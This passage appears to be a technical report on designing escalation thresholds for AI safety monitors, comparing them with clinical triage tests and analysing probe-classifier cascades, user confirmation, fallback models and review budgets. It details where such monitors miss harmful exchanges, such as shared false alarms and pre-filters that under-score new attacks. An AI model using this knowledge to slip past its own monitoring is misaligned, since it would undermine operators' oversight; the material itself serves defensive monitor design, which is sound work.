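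Observed patients did much worse than those ruled out, although most had not had a heart attack. Their median age was 74 in both cities, and many had other heart disease. A middling troponin value is often a sign of an illness other than the one the doctors were testing for. Escalated exchanges may also involve a different problem, for example if a monitor for cyber misuse gives a middling score to a message about fraud. Reviewers should be able to record that problem as well as confirm or reject the one the monitor tests for.

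Observed patients in Dongying also spent longer in the emergency department, a median of 7.4 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for those ruled out and 5.8 for those ruled in. The ESC's 2020 guidelines recommend a third troponin measurement three hours after the first to help settle observed cases.

Yildirim and colleagues looked for a way to release some patients sooner. Their rule required a low score on GRACE, an established risk score based on eight clinical measurements such as age and blood pressure, and at most one abnormal result among several other blood markers. It selected 332 of the 961 observed patients. None died within 30 days, and three died within a year. The researchers chose the rule using these same patients but then confirmed it in the Hamburg group. The main weakness is that they didn't systematically record later heart attacks, so the rule could be missing heart attacks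 that patients survive.

### A randomised trial of the algorithm

These studies show how well the algorithm sorts patients, but a randomised trial is needed to show whether using it improves their health. *A Randomized Trial of a 1-Hour Troponin T Protocol* (Chew, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2019) reported the first results of RAPID-TnT, which randomly assigned 3,378 patients at four emergency departments in Adelaide to the one-hour algorithm or the usual three-hour protocol. Under the usual protocol, the laboratory gave doctors exact troponin values only above 29 and reported the rest as "29 or less".

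The algorithm looked successful after 30 days. Emergency departments using it sent 45% of patients straight home, compared with 32% under the usual protocol, and 1.0% of patients in each group had died or had a heart attack. Among patients discharged under the algorithm, the rate was 0.4%.

The one-year results were less favourable. Lambrakis and colleagues found that 5.0% of patients in the algorithm group had died or had a heart attack, compared with 3.8% in the usual-care group. That difference could be due to chance (hazard ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.83). Among patients whose first value was 29 or less, the figures were 3.7% and 2.3%, and chance is a less likely explanation (hazard ratio 1.60, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.46). Only doctors in the algorithm group could see these patients' exact values.

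This is fairly weak evidence of harm. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The subgroup also included 92% of all participants, many of whom the algorithm had ruled out, so the extra events can't simply be attributed to the observed patients.

Still, Lambrakis and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Doctors in the algorithm group ordered fewer stress tests, which can reveal narrowed arteries in patients who aren't having a heart attack. For patients with slightly raised troponin values, they ordered more coronary angiograms, which are invasive examinations of the heart's arteries (11.2% of patients in the subgroup, compared with 8.3%). The protocol told doctors to repeat the troponin test for observed patients but didn't specify who should have an angiogram. The researchers call for randomised trials of how to manage patients with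 intermediate values.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's pathology

Amyloid plaques are protein deposits in the brain and an early sign of Alzheimer's disease. Doctors can confirm them with a PET scan or a spinal fluid test, but scans are expensive and the fluid test requires a lumbar puncture. A blood test for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that increases as plaques form, could spare most patients both procedures.

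Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, evaluated a blood test for Alzheimer's disease in 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms, in five groups from Sweden, Spain and Italy. They used one group, from Malmö, to set two cut-offs, one at 95% sensitivity and one at 95% specificity, the same kind of target as in two-graph ROC. They then applied both cut-offs unchanged to the other four groups. Results for 12% to 17% of people fell between the cut-offs, and the test was right for 92% to 94% of the rest.

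The results from primary care show that the middle zone contained the cases the test could not resolve. With a single cut-off, the test was right for 85% of all patients. With two, it gave no answer for the 16% in the middle zone and was right for 92% of the rest. Both approaches give the same answers outside the zone, so the single cut-off must have been right for only about half the patients inside it, which is about as accurate as guessing at random.

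The cut-offs transferred well between clinics except in Brescia, where only 84% of negative results were correct, compared with at least 90% in every other group. This illustrates the effect of prevalence, since 71% of the Brescia patients had Alzheimer's pathology.

The CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, an industry-backed group, has set a limit of 20% on the size of the middle group. *Age‐related increase in plasma p‐tau217 in amyloid‐beta–negative cognitively unimpaired individuals* (Mammel, Gonzalez‐Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit and reports results from another manufacturer's p-tau217 test on 360 people with normal cognition and no plaques on a scan. Overall, 13.1% had intermediate results, which is within the limit. But the share rose with age, from 6.1% among people under 70 to 13.2% among those aged 70 to 80 and 32.5% among those over 80.

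The oldest group had only 40 members, so the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. Palmqvist and colleagues found a smaller effect, with 19% to 20% of older patients and those with kidney disease having inconclusive results. Both studies still show that an acceptable average can hide a group that gets many more inconclusive results. None of the people Mammel and colleagues tested had plaques, so every follow-up scan would have been unnecessary.

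The test also saves less money when the middle group is larger. Palmqvist and colleagues estimate that it could cut costs by up to 81% compared with scanning everyone, if the 14.7% of patients with intermediate results get further testing. At the same prices, a middle group of 32.5% would reduce the saving to about 63%.

One way to shrink the undecided group is to divide p-tau217 by the level of another protein, Aβ42. This ratio left 7% to 10% of patients undecided, compared with 15% to 16% for p-tau217 alone. But in primary care the ratio was less accurate for the patients who received an answer. A smaller undecided group is therefore an improvement only if the extra decisions are accurate enough.

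US regulators cleared a test based on this ratio in May 2025. *Ruling in, ruling out* (Wisch and Ances, 2025) describes the supporting study of 499 people, in which 91.7% of positive and 97.3% of negative results were correct. About 20% of people had indeterminate results, at least twice the share that Palmqvist and colleagues found for the ratio. The full regulatory review isn't public, so it is hard to tell whether the patients or the cut-offs explain the difference.

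Patients with an indeterminate result usually need a scan or a lumbar puncture. Wisch and Ances suggest that repeating the blood test might be enough for some, because p-tau217 levels vary from week to week. The evidence comes from 20 healthy adults and a different test. They also point out, much as the RAPID-TnT researchers did for chest pain, that people in the indeterminate range have received little attention from researchers.

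### Mammograms that get more or less attention

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could show which mammograms need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening and half standard double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

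The AI only determined how much review each case received. No score was low enough to clear a woman without a radiologist or high enough to diagnose cancer. This setup therefore differs from a monitor with two thresholds, and it didn't test a rule-out zone that no one reads, like the one in the Safety-Aware ROC.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference is the 12% in AusDoc's headline, but it could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues claim only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which they had defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher.

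The evidence for better detection is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*, earlier results from the trial showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work. But Lund University, which ran the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of these marks.

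In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used AI at a public hospital only to decide whom to examine first. The model, Mirai, estimated each woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. They set the threshold to flag the 10% of women at highest estimated risk, based on 114,229 earlier mammograms and on how many women the clinic could examine the same day. In use, the threshold flagged 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%.

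On one or two days a week, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and any further imaging on the same day. Of the 100 who accepted, 94 got the immediate reading. Radiologists wanted more images for 31 women, and 26 had them that day. The median time from screening to the end of this further imaging was 1.3 hours, compared with 853 hours (about 35 days) for flagged women on other days. Women who weren't flagged waited no longer than usual.

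The flagged group contained 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found. Screening found cancer in 3.2% of flagged women and 0.2% of the others. Radiologists found the eight cancers among unflagged women because they still read every mammogram.

Radiologists asked for more images for 31% of the women in the fast track, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on other days. They knew that the AI had flagged the fast-track patients, which may have made them more suspicious, and it was also easier to order images while the patient was still there. Reviewers who know that a monitor escalated an exchange could also become more willing to block it. An operator should therefore measure the reviewer's specificity under real review conditions.

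The study was small and took place at one hospital, and staff availability determined which days offered the fast track. The minimum follow-up was three months, so the study provides little evidence about cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed. But the reduction in waiting times is too large for these limitations to explain. The researchers also warn about workload, citing an earlier study by Friedewald and colleagues in which a threshold meant to flag 14% of women flagged 29%.

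### What monitor operators can adopt

An operator should decide what will happen to escalated cases before choosing how many to escalate. RAPID-TnT suggests that doctors need to know what to do if the next test is unclear, as well as which test to run. A monitor's policy should likewise cover cases where a reviewer can't decide or no reviewer is free. At UCSF, women who couldn't have an immediate reading returned to the ordinary queue. The cost formulas provide a similar fallback for monitors, the single threshold. In the running example, the service would block unreviewed exchanges scoring above 2.27 and pass the others.

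The next step also has to add information. A third troponin test helps because a heart attack develops over several hours. Scoring the same text again with the same monitor usually adds little, but a later message in the conversation might clarify the user's purpose.

A limit on the size of the middle group is worth copying, but it should depend on how many reviews the staff can do well rather than being set at the same 20%. More than half the patients in the study by Palmqvist and colleagues had Alzheimer's pathology, so further tests often found it. In the running example, 20% of traffic would mean 200,000 reviews a day, and nearly all would be of benign exchanges. The cost-based zone contains only 4.6% of traffic.

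The results for people over 80 show why the operator should also check that limit separately for different kinds of users. If security researchers' benign messages score 1 point higher on average than other people's, a monitor using the example's cost-based thresholds would escalate 23% of the researchers' benign messages, compared with 4.6% of everyone else's. The average for the whole service can hide this difference, as it can with false positives.

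Cardiologists and screening programmes also follow up the people they send home, and operators need an equivalent for passed exchanges. The negative predictive value is a poor measure for this purpose because harmful exchanges are so rare. The monitor in the running example passes 9.2% of harmful exchanges, while the troponin algorithm ruled out only about 1% to 2% of heart attacks. Yet the monitor has the higher negative predictive value, at 99.99% compared with 99.5% to 99.8% in the troponin studies.

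An operator could match the cardiologists' sensitivity of 99% by lowering the pass threshold to 0.67. With the block threshold unchanged, reviews would rise from 46,300 to about 249,000 a day. Given the example's other trade-offs, the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if stopping one harmful exchange were worth about 2,000 false blocks, instead of 100.

### Where the comparison breaks down

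The biggest difference is that doctors often learn when they were wrong. A woman with a missed cancer eventually develops symptoms or attends her next screening, and a patient with a missed heart attack often returns to hospital. Boeddinghaus and colleagues also had two cardiologists determine every patient's final diagnosis, including those the algorithm had ruled out, using records from up to 90 days after the visit.

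Nothing comparable happens to most passed exchanges. A user who gets harmful help has no reason to report it, and any damage may occur elsewhere, months later, with no visible link to the conversation.

Random audits can partly serve the purpose that follow-up serves in medicine, but they require many labels when misses are this rare. Interval cancers in MASAI's AI group were about 16 times as common as harmful exchanges are among those passed in the example. To compare the misses of two monitors as precisely as MASAI compared its two groups, an operator would have to label roughly 850,000 passed exchanges from each monitor.

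Waiting is also easier in a hospital, where staff can watch a patient for three hours and intervene if the condition worsens. A monitor's operator has to either hold the answer back until the review ends, which annoys harmless users, or release it first and risk finishing the review too late to prevent harm. Pausing one risky action during an AI agent's long task may be less disruptive than delaying every answer in a live chat.

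Clinical triage gives little support for blocking without review. A patient whom the troponin algorithm rules in still sees a doctor, and a high AI score on a mammogram leads to more reading, not to surgery. The cost-based policy in the running example automatically blocks every exchange that scores above 2.98, although only 26% of them are harmful. The serious consequences of missed harm can justify this, but users need a way to correct mistakes.

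An appeal that leads to a quick review would make a block more like a medical rule-in and reduce H, the harm of blocking a benign exchange. If appeals halved H in the example and the other values stayed the same, the block threshold would fall from 7.8% to 3.6%. The operator would have to weigh this benefit against the cost of handling appeals, and harmful users could appeal too.

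## Choosing what an escalated case goes to

The running example has treated review as a single step with a fixed accuracy and cost. In practice, an operator can choose between several next steps that differ in more than cost.

| Next step | Delay | Main cost | What it adds | Effect on a harmless user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier | Under a second to several seconds | Computing | A better reading of the same exchange | Usually none |
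| Question to the user | Until the user replies | The user's attention | What the user wants | An interruption |
| Weaker model or limited answer | Almost none | A less useful answer | No new information | A worse answer |
| Human reviewer | Minutes or longer | Wages | Judgement about context and policy | A wait, and some loss of privacy |

The formula for the value of review works for any next step that ends in a verdict. Suppose the reviewer in the example is a person, and the operator also has a classifier that is slightly less accurate (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.93) but costs a hundredth as much. The two are equally good when

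90p − 0.05(1 − p) − 0.1 = 85p − 0.07(1 − p) − 0.001

which gives p = 1.6%, a score of 2.43. Below that score, the person's extra accuracy isn't worth the extra cost. The best policy then sends scores between 1.44 and 2.43 to the classifier and scores between 2.43 and 2.98 to a person. People review about 6,400 exchanges a day instead of 46,300, and net benefit rises from 784 to about 815. This assumes that neither reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor, which is often false.

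### A stronger model for the uncertain scores

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade, a cheap classifier that passes its uncertain cases to an expensive one. The cheap one is a probe and the expensive one a prompted model. With two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the decision is:

- negative if the probe score is at or below τ₁
- the prompted model's verdict if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂
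- positive if the score is at or above τ₂

The simplest way to set the thresholds is to escalate every score within a fixed distance of the probe's single threshold, which gives a symmetric band. Choosing τ₁ and τ₂ separately can do better, because the zone can then extend further on one side. In the running example, choosing them separately hardly matters, since the cost-based thresholds lie 0.60 below and 0.71 above the single threshold of 2.27. But with a reviewer who never errs, the zone should run from 1.50 to 4.53, about three times as far above the single threshold as below it.

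To find the best pairs of thresholds, the Gemini researchers start by sending every labelled case to the prompted model. They then let the probe decide more of the cases with the lowest or highest scores, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per model call avoided. This is fast because a change at one end doesn't affect the other.

The researchers compared the monitors by the same weighted error rate they used to set single thresholds. The probe alone had an error of 2.64%, and the prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an error of 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives both 8% and about 3% as the share of cases that the lowest-error cascade sent to Flash.

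A cascade can outperform both of its parts when they make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of short benign security questions, about twice the probe's rate, but it missed only 13.5% of harmful multi-turn conversations, about half the probe's rate.

Escalating more cases than the optimum raised the error again, because the probe would have handled the extra cases better than Flash. Cascades with Flash also did better than cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

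The evidence is much stronger for the cost saving than for the accuracy gain. Most settings had overlapping confidence intervals, and the researchers traced the curve of possible cascades on the test data, which overstates how well the best points perform.

### A cascade without a block zone at the first stage

Anthropic built a cascade in which the first score alone never blocks anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. Exchanges below the probe's threshold pass, and all the others go to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two log-odds:

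final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", which recorded its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage released about 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were flagged. That share includes correctly flagged queries, so wrongly flagged ones made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

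The system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the researchers' baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange. Escalation explains only part of the reduction. An earlier two-stage version cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but its newer second-stage classifier would have cut it threefold on its own. The first stage of that version, a small language model, accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it read all traffic, while the second stage read only about a tenth of it. Replacing the small model with a probe cut compute roughly another eightfold.

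The cheaper system refused 0.050% of traffic, slightly more than the baseline's 0.038%. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the cheaper system and two in 226,000 on the baseline. These counts of weaknesses are too small to show which system is safer.

If the reviewer's verdict is final, leaving out the block zone lets more harmful exchanges through. Suppose that in the running example, every exchange above the pass threshold goes to review. The service then stops 817 harmful exchanges a day instead of 868, because the reviewer releases a tenth of those that the service would have blocked automatically. False blocks fall from 3,750 to 2,370, but net benefit also falls, from 784 to 745.

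Anthropic's weighted average should avoid most of this loss, because a very high probe score still counts after the classifier has read the exchange. The equivalent rule in the example is to block any exchange that had more than an 8.7% chance of being harmful before review, even if the reviewer considers it benign. With that rule, leaving out the block zone lowers net benefit by only about 2, because of some 2,000 extra reviews. An operator whose second stage is a classifier that takes little compute can therefore do without automatic blocking on the first score. If the reviewers are people, automatic blocking also spares them from reading exchanges that will be blocked whatever they decide.

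### When the second look repeats the first one's mistakes

A second review that makes exactly the same mistakes as the monitor is useless. If it shares only some of those mistakes, the effect depends on whether the shared ones are misses or false alarms.

In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) analyze two ways to combine a pair of medical tests. In their rule-out design, the first test clears patients with low scores and the second test decides the rest, so patients count as positive only if both tests are positive. In their rule-in design, a positive result on either test is enough. They prove, for several common statistical models of how two scores vary together, that rule-out works better when the tests' scores are more correlated among sick patients and less correlated among healthy ones. The opposite holds for rule-in.

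The rule-out result makes sense because sick patients whom the first test clears never get the second. If both tests tend to miss the same patients, the second would have missed many of these anyway, so skipping it misses few extra cases. A healthy patient becomes a false positive only by testing positive on both, which happens less often when the tests' false alarms are unrelated.

A monitor with two thresholds rules out cases with low scores and rules in cases with high ones, so the two effects partly cancel. The next table shows how much remains if the reviewer in the running example also works from a normally distributed score and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 over all traffic. It compares a reviewer whose scores are unrelated to the monitor's with one whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the monitor's within each class. The pass threshold is 1.67 throughout.

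| Correlation | Harmful stopped, no block threshold | Harmful stopped, block threshold 2.98 | Benign blocked, no block threshold | Benign blocked, block threshold 2.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 817 | 868 | 2,370 | 3,750 |
| 0.5 | 839 | 856 | 11,700 | 12,500 |

Correlation between the monitor and the reviewer on harmful exchanges helps slightly without a block threshold and hurts slightly with one, as the theory predicts. Correlation on benign exchanges is far more damaging because it lowers the reviewer's specificity on escalated exchanges from 95% to 76%. With the block threshold, net benefit drops from 784 to about 685. An operator choosing a reviewer should therefore first check whether it raises the same false alarms as the monitor.

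Mammography seems well suited to ruling out. Mastrianni and colleagues measured the correlation between AI scores and radiologists' assessments in three collections of images:

| Collection | Correlation among healthy cases | Correlation among cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Emory University, United States | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Karolinska University Hospital, Sweden | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Radboud University, Netherlands (one radiologist) | 0.29 | 0.45 |

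In the Emory images, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. The researchers calculated that if an AI with 85% sensitivity and 50% specificity had first cleared the cases it scored as negative, sensitivity would have fallen to 69.7% and specificity would have risen to 88.2%. If the AI's errors had been independent of the radiologists', sensitivity would have fallen further, to 0.763 × 0.85 = 64.9%. In the Swedish data, an AI that cleared half of the healthy women raised specificity from about 89% to 94% and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast-density group. These calculations assume that radiologists would keep the same standards if they knew an AI had removed the easy cases, which Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely.

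In the Dutch data, every combination of the AI and the radiologist did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone. So adding a person to an accurate monitor won't necessarily improve it.

For AI monitors, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and a classifier also caught more harmful exchanges than averaging the scores of two classifiers. One likely reason is that a probe reads the model's internal activations, while both classifiers read the text.

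Averaging two scores separates the classes better when the scores' correlation is low in both classes. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2). With means 3 apart, as in the running example, the classes are 4.2 standard deviations apart if ρ is 0 and 3.5 if it is 0.5. The researchers measured the correlation on attempts to obtain dangerous information. An operator should measure it on benign traffic too, since shared false alarms caused most of the loss in performance in the example.

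### Asking the user

Some actions can't be judged safe or harmful without knowing what the user wants. If an AI agent proposes to delete old files from a shared folder, a stronger classifier may be no better than a weak one at telling whether the user still needs them, but the user can answer immediately.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small language model to choose between executing an agent's proposed action, asking the user about it and refusing it. They labelled 9,203 actions, including many on working copies of business software such as ticketing systems and medical records. The model gives each option a probability, and the rule is:

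- refuse if refusing is the most probable option
- otherwise, execute if P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) is at least τ
- otherwise, ask

Changing τ moves the boundary between executing and asking but never overrides a refusal.

On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry chose correctly 91% of the time and refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The most accurate general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 73% of the time, but only Safety Sentry had been trained on labels of this kind.

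Safety Sentry's lead was smaller on an email service it hadn't seen in training, at 85% compared with 81%. The reported percentages imply that this test had 198 actions, so the difference is nine actions. On this service, it also asked needlessly about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed, three times the earlier rate.

The operator sets τ by hand. The main results use 0.68, which minimised the sum of the two asking errors on the test set itself, although a value of 0.65 chosen on separate data gave comparable results. Costs offer a more principled way to choose. Let M be the harm of executing an action that needed a question, and a the annoyance of a needless question. If q is the probability that an action the model doesn't refuse is fine to execute, asking is better when (1 − q)M > qa, so

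τ = M / (M + a)

A threshold of 0.68 then means that failing to ask a needed question is only about twice as bad as asking a needless one. That ratio seems too low for an agent that can delete files. On the ticketing system, the threshold that minimised the two errors was 0.38, which would make a needless question the worse error. These figures assume that the probabilities are calibrated and that 34% of actions call for a question, as in the test set. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, and the probabilities would then need the same correction for prevalence as a monitor's.

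Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to check each action, on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent needed. The effect on users' attention may be a bigger problem than the delay, since Chen and colleagues warn that frequent questions teach users to approve actions without thinking. Asking the user also does little to stop deliberate misuse, because a user who wants the harmful result will confirm the action. It suits accidents and misunderstandings, where the user and the operator both want to avoid the harm.

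### A weaker model or a more limited answer

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable model, then Claude Opus 4.8, handled requests related to biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or copying Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. The service told users whenever it switched models, which it did in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic called the switch "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that some users had complained of too much blocking by earlier filters.

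A fallback doesn't make the operator any more certain about the exchange. It reduces the cost of being wrong in either direction. If the weaker answer costs a benign user H_f and prevents harm worth B_f when the user is harmful, its expected value is

p·B_f − (1 − p)H_f

Suppose H_f is 0.1, a tenth of the harm of a block, and B_f is 80, compared with 100 for a block. In the running example, the fallback is then best when the probability of harm is between 0.12% and 0.50% (scores from 1.57 to 2.04), and review is best from 0.50% up to the block threshold of 7.8%. Adding the fallback cuts reviews from 46,300 to about 19,500 a day and raises net benefit from 784 to 792.

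The result depends heavily on how much harm the weaker model prevents. If B_f were 50, the fallback would not be the best choice at any score. An operator therefore needs to test both how much the weaker model would help a harmful user and how well it serves everyone else. The same formula applies to a limited answer from the original model, such as a general explanation without detailed instructions.

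### Setting the threshold from a review budget

An operator may already know how many cases the next step can handle. In web security, fast software often decides which requests to a website are harmless and sends the rest to a slower analysis. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, set the threshold for such a system so that a chosen share b of benign requests scores above it:

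threshold = the (1 − b) quantile of benign scores

The method doesn't require cost or prevalence estimates, or harmful examples. But it controls only the workload, so the operator has to measure misses separately.

The researchers measured escalation rates for seven types of attack, each time leaving the tested type out of everything they used to fit the system. With a budget of 5%, the two best models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every type. With a budget of 0.1%, Jev escalated 82% to 97% and Clef 68% to 91%. ModernBERT, a language model the researchers trained on the other attack types, did far worse on one type. It escalated only 50% to 81% of those attacks with the 5% budget, depending on the training run, although it caught nearly all of them when its training data included that type.

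Putting a low-compute filter in front of the fast model caused another kind of miss. The researchers used hand-written rules to forward the most suspicious fifth of traffic to Jev. This combination escalated 73% of recent attacks, compared with 98% for Jev alone, because the rules scored many of the new attacks too low to be forwarded.

Jev's median response time was 0.3 seconds. The researchers consider such hosted models better suited to checking a copy of the traffic than to holding up each request. In their cost comparison, with an escalation budget of b, the slow stage has a higher total cost than the fast one once a single review costs more than 1/b fast checks, which is 20 checks for a budget of 5% and 1,000 for a budget of 0.1%. A human review costs far more than 1,000 runs of a probe, so review will usually be the larger cost for a monitor that escalates to people.

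A budget implies a value of B, just as a hard limit on an error rate does. The next table applies the three budgets to the running example, with the usual reviewer and review cost.

| Benign traffic above the threshold | Pass threshold | Harmful exchanges passed without review | Value of B that would justify the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 8.8% | 108 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 1.5 |

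An operator who considers stopping one harmful exchange worth 100 false blocks, but can review only 0.1% of benign traffic, would miss more than half of all harmful exchanges with human reviewers alone. The classifier from the start of this section would cover most of that gap, because its price makes it worth using on every exchange that scores between 1.44 and 2.43.

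## Keeping the review workload within capacity

The cost-based thresholds in the running example send 46,300 exchanges a day to review. If staff can read only 2,000, the operator has to choose which ones. Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of choice since 1970 under the name selective classification, or classification with a reject option. A selective classifier can decline to decide a case, which for a monitor means escalating it.

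### Coverage and the errors that remain

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes a selective classifier by two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases it decides. Selective risk is the average loss over those cases, which equals their error rate if every mistake counts as 1. Escalating the hardest cases lowers both. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage, and researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it.

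*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the idea to deep learning. The user chooses an error rate, and the method finds a confidence threshold above which the model's decisions stay below that rate with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model decided almost 60% of the images, with a guarantee that the right label would be missing from its five best guesses for only 2% of those.

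An operator can fix the cost of a review, the highest acceptable selective risk or the lowest acceptable coverage, which limits the share of cases reviewed. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy is to escalate the cases with the highest expected loss, whichever of the three the operator fixes. An operator who can review only 0.2% of traffic should therefore set the escalation threshold as if each review cost more than it does.

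### Chow's rule

The version with a fixed review cost goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful. On average, passing it loses pB and blocking it loses (1 − p)H. A reviewer who never errs loses nothing except the cost of the review, c. Review is the cheapest of the three when c < pB and c < (1 − p)H, which means

c/B < p < 1 − c/H

Chow weighted both kinds of error equally. With B = H = 1, the zone runs from c to 1 − c, which is how *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. The general version, for any B and H, is the cost-based rule with a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

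In the running example, the rule's zone of 0.1% to 90% leads to 67,600 reviews a day. If the operator used this zone with the usual reviewer, net benefit would fall from 784 to 745 despite 21,000 extra reviews.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another approach, which finds the two thresholds as points on the ROC curve. Pietraszek's version chooses thresholds that minimise the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a limit, which is the problem facing an operator with a fixed number of reviewers.

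### Why a low error rate is the wrong target

Most work on selective classification counts every error equally, which fails when harm is rare. In the running example, a monitor that passes everything has an error rate of 0.1% and needs no reviews. It would easily meet the 2% target from the ImageNet experiment. The single threshold of 2.27, which counts a missed harmful exchange as 100 false blocks, has an error rate of about 1.2% because it blocks 11,700 benign exchanges to stop 768 harmful ones. Under that weighting, it is still far better than passing everything.

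If all errors count equally, the best single cut-off is a score of 3.80, where an exchange is as likely to be harmful as not. Only 21% of harmful exchanges score above that. The least confident decisions are also around 3.80, so an operator who escalates those puts the indeterminate zone in the wrong place. With 2,000 reviews a day, the zone would run from 2.96 to 4.64. Net benefit would be only 466, compared with 651 for the single threshold at 2.27 with no reviewers, even though the error rate among decided cases would fall from 0.086% to 0.049%.

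*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy alone often fails when one class is much rarer than the other, and recommends allowing other loss functions. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) finds that Chow's rule with arbitrary thresholds wastefully rejects many positive cases. The area under the risk coverage curve is also a poor fit for monitors because it averages over all levels of coverage, while an operator who can review 2,000 of a million exchanges only needs to know the risk at 99.8% coverage.

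Weighting each error by the loss it causes, instead of counting errors, shows where to centre the zone. The expected loss of the better automatic decision is then the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H, which is highest at the single threshold, where the two are equal.

### Using 2,000 reviews a day

With an imperfect reviewer, the operator should rank exchanges by how much a review improves on the better automatic decision. That value also peaks at the single threshold, 2.27, and falls on both sides, so a limited number of reviews should start there and extend in both directions. In the running example, 2,000 reviews cover only the scores from 2.26 to 2.33. Most of this band lies above the threshold because the value of a review falls more slowly as the probability of harm rises than as it drops.

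The table compares ways to spend the same 2,000 reviews.

| Policy | Thresholds | Harmful exchanges stopped | Benign exchanges blocked | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, no reviews | 2.27 | 768 | 11,700 | 651 |
| Fill outward from the single threshold | 2.26 and 2.33 | 768 | 10,000 | 666 |
| Keep the cost-based block threshold, raise the pass threshold | 2.71 and 2.98 | 603 | 1,550 | 586 |
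| Keep the rule that 90% of blocked exchanges are harmful, raise the pass threshold | 2.95 and 4.22 | 480 | 92 | 477 |
| Escalate the least confident decisions | 2.96 and 4.64 | 469 | 78 | 466 |

Filling outward adds about 15 to net benefit by releasing about 1,600 benign exchanges that the service would otherwise have blocked. The number of harmful exchanges stopped hardly changes.

The last three policies do worse than having no reviewers because they pass everything that the staff have no time to read. When capacity is short, the operator should lower the block threshold as well as raise the pass threshold. This produces about 10,000 false blocks a day. The 90% rule produces only 92, some 9,950 fewer, but misses 288 more harms. Choosing it makes sense only if stopping a harmful exchange is worth less than about 35 false blocks, instead of the 100 assumed here.

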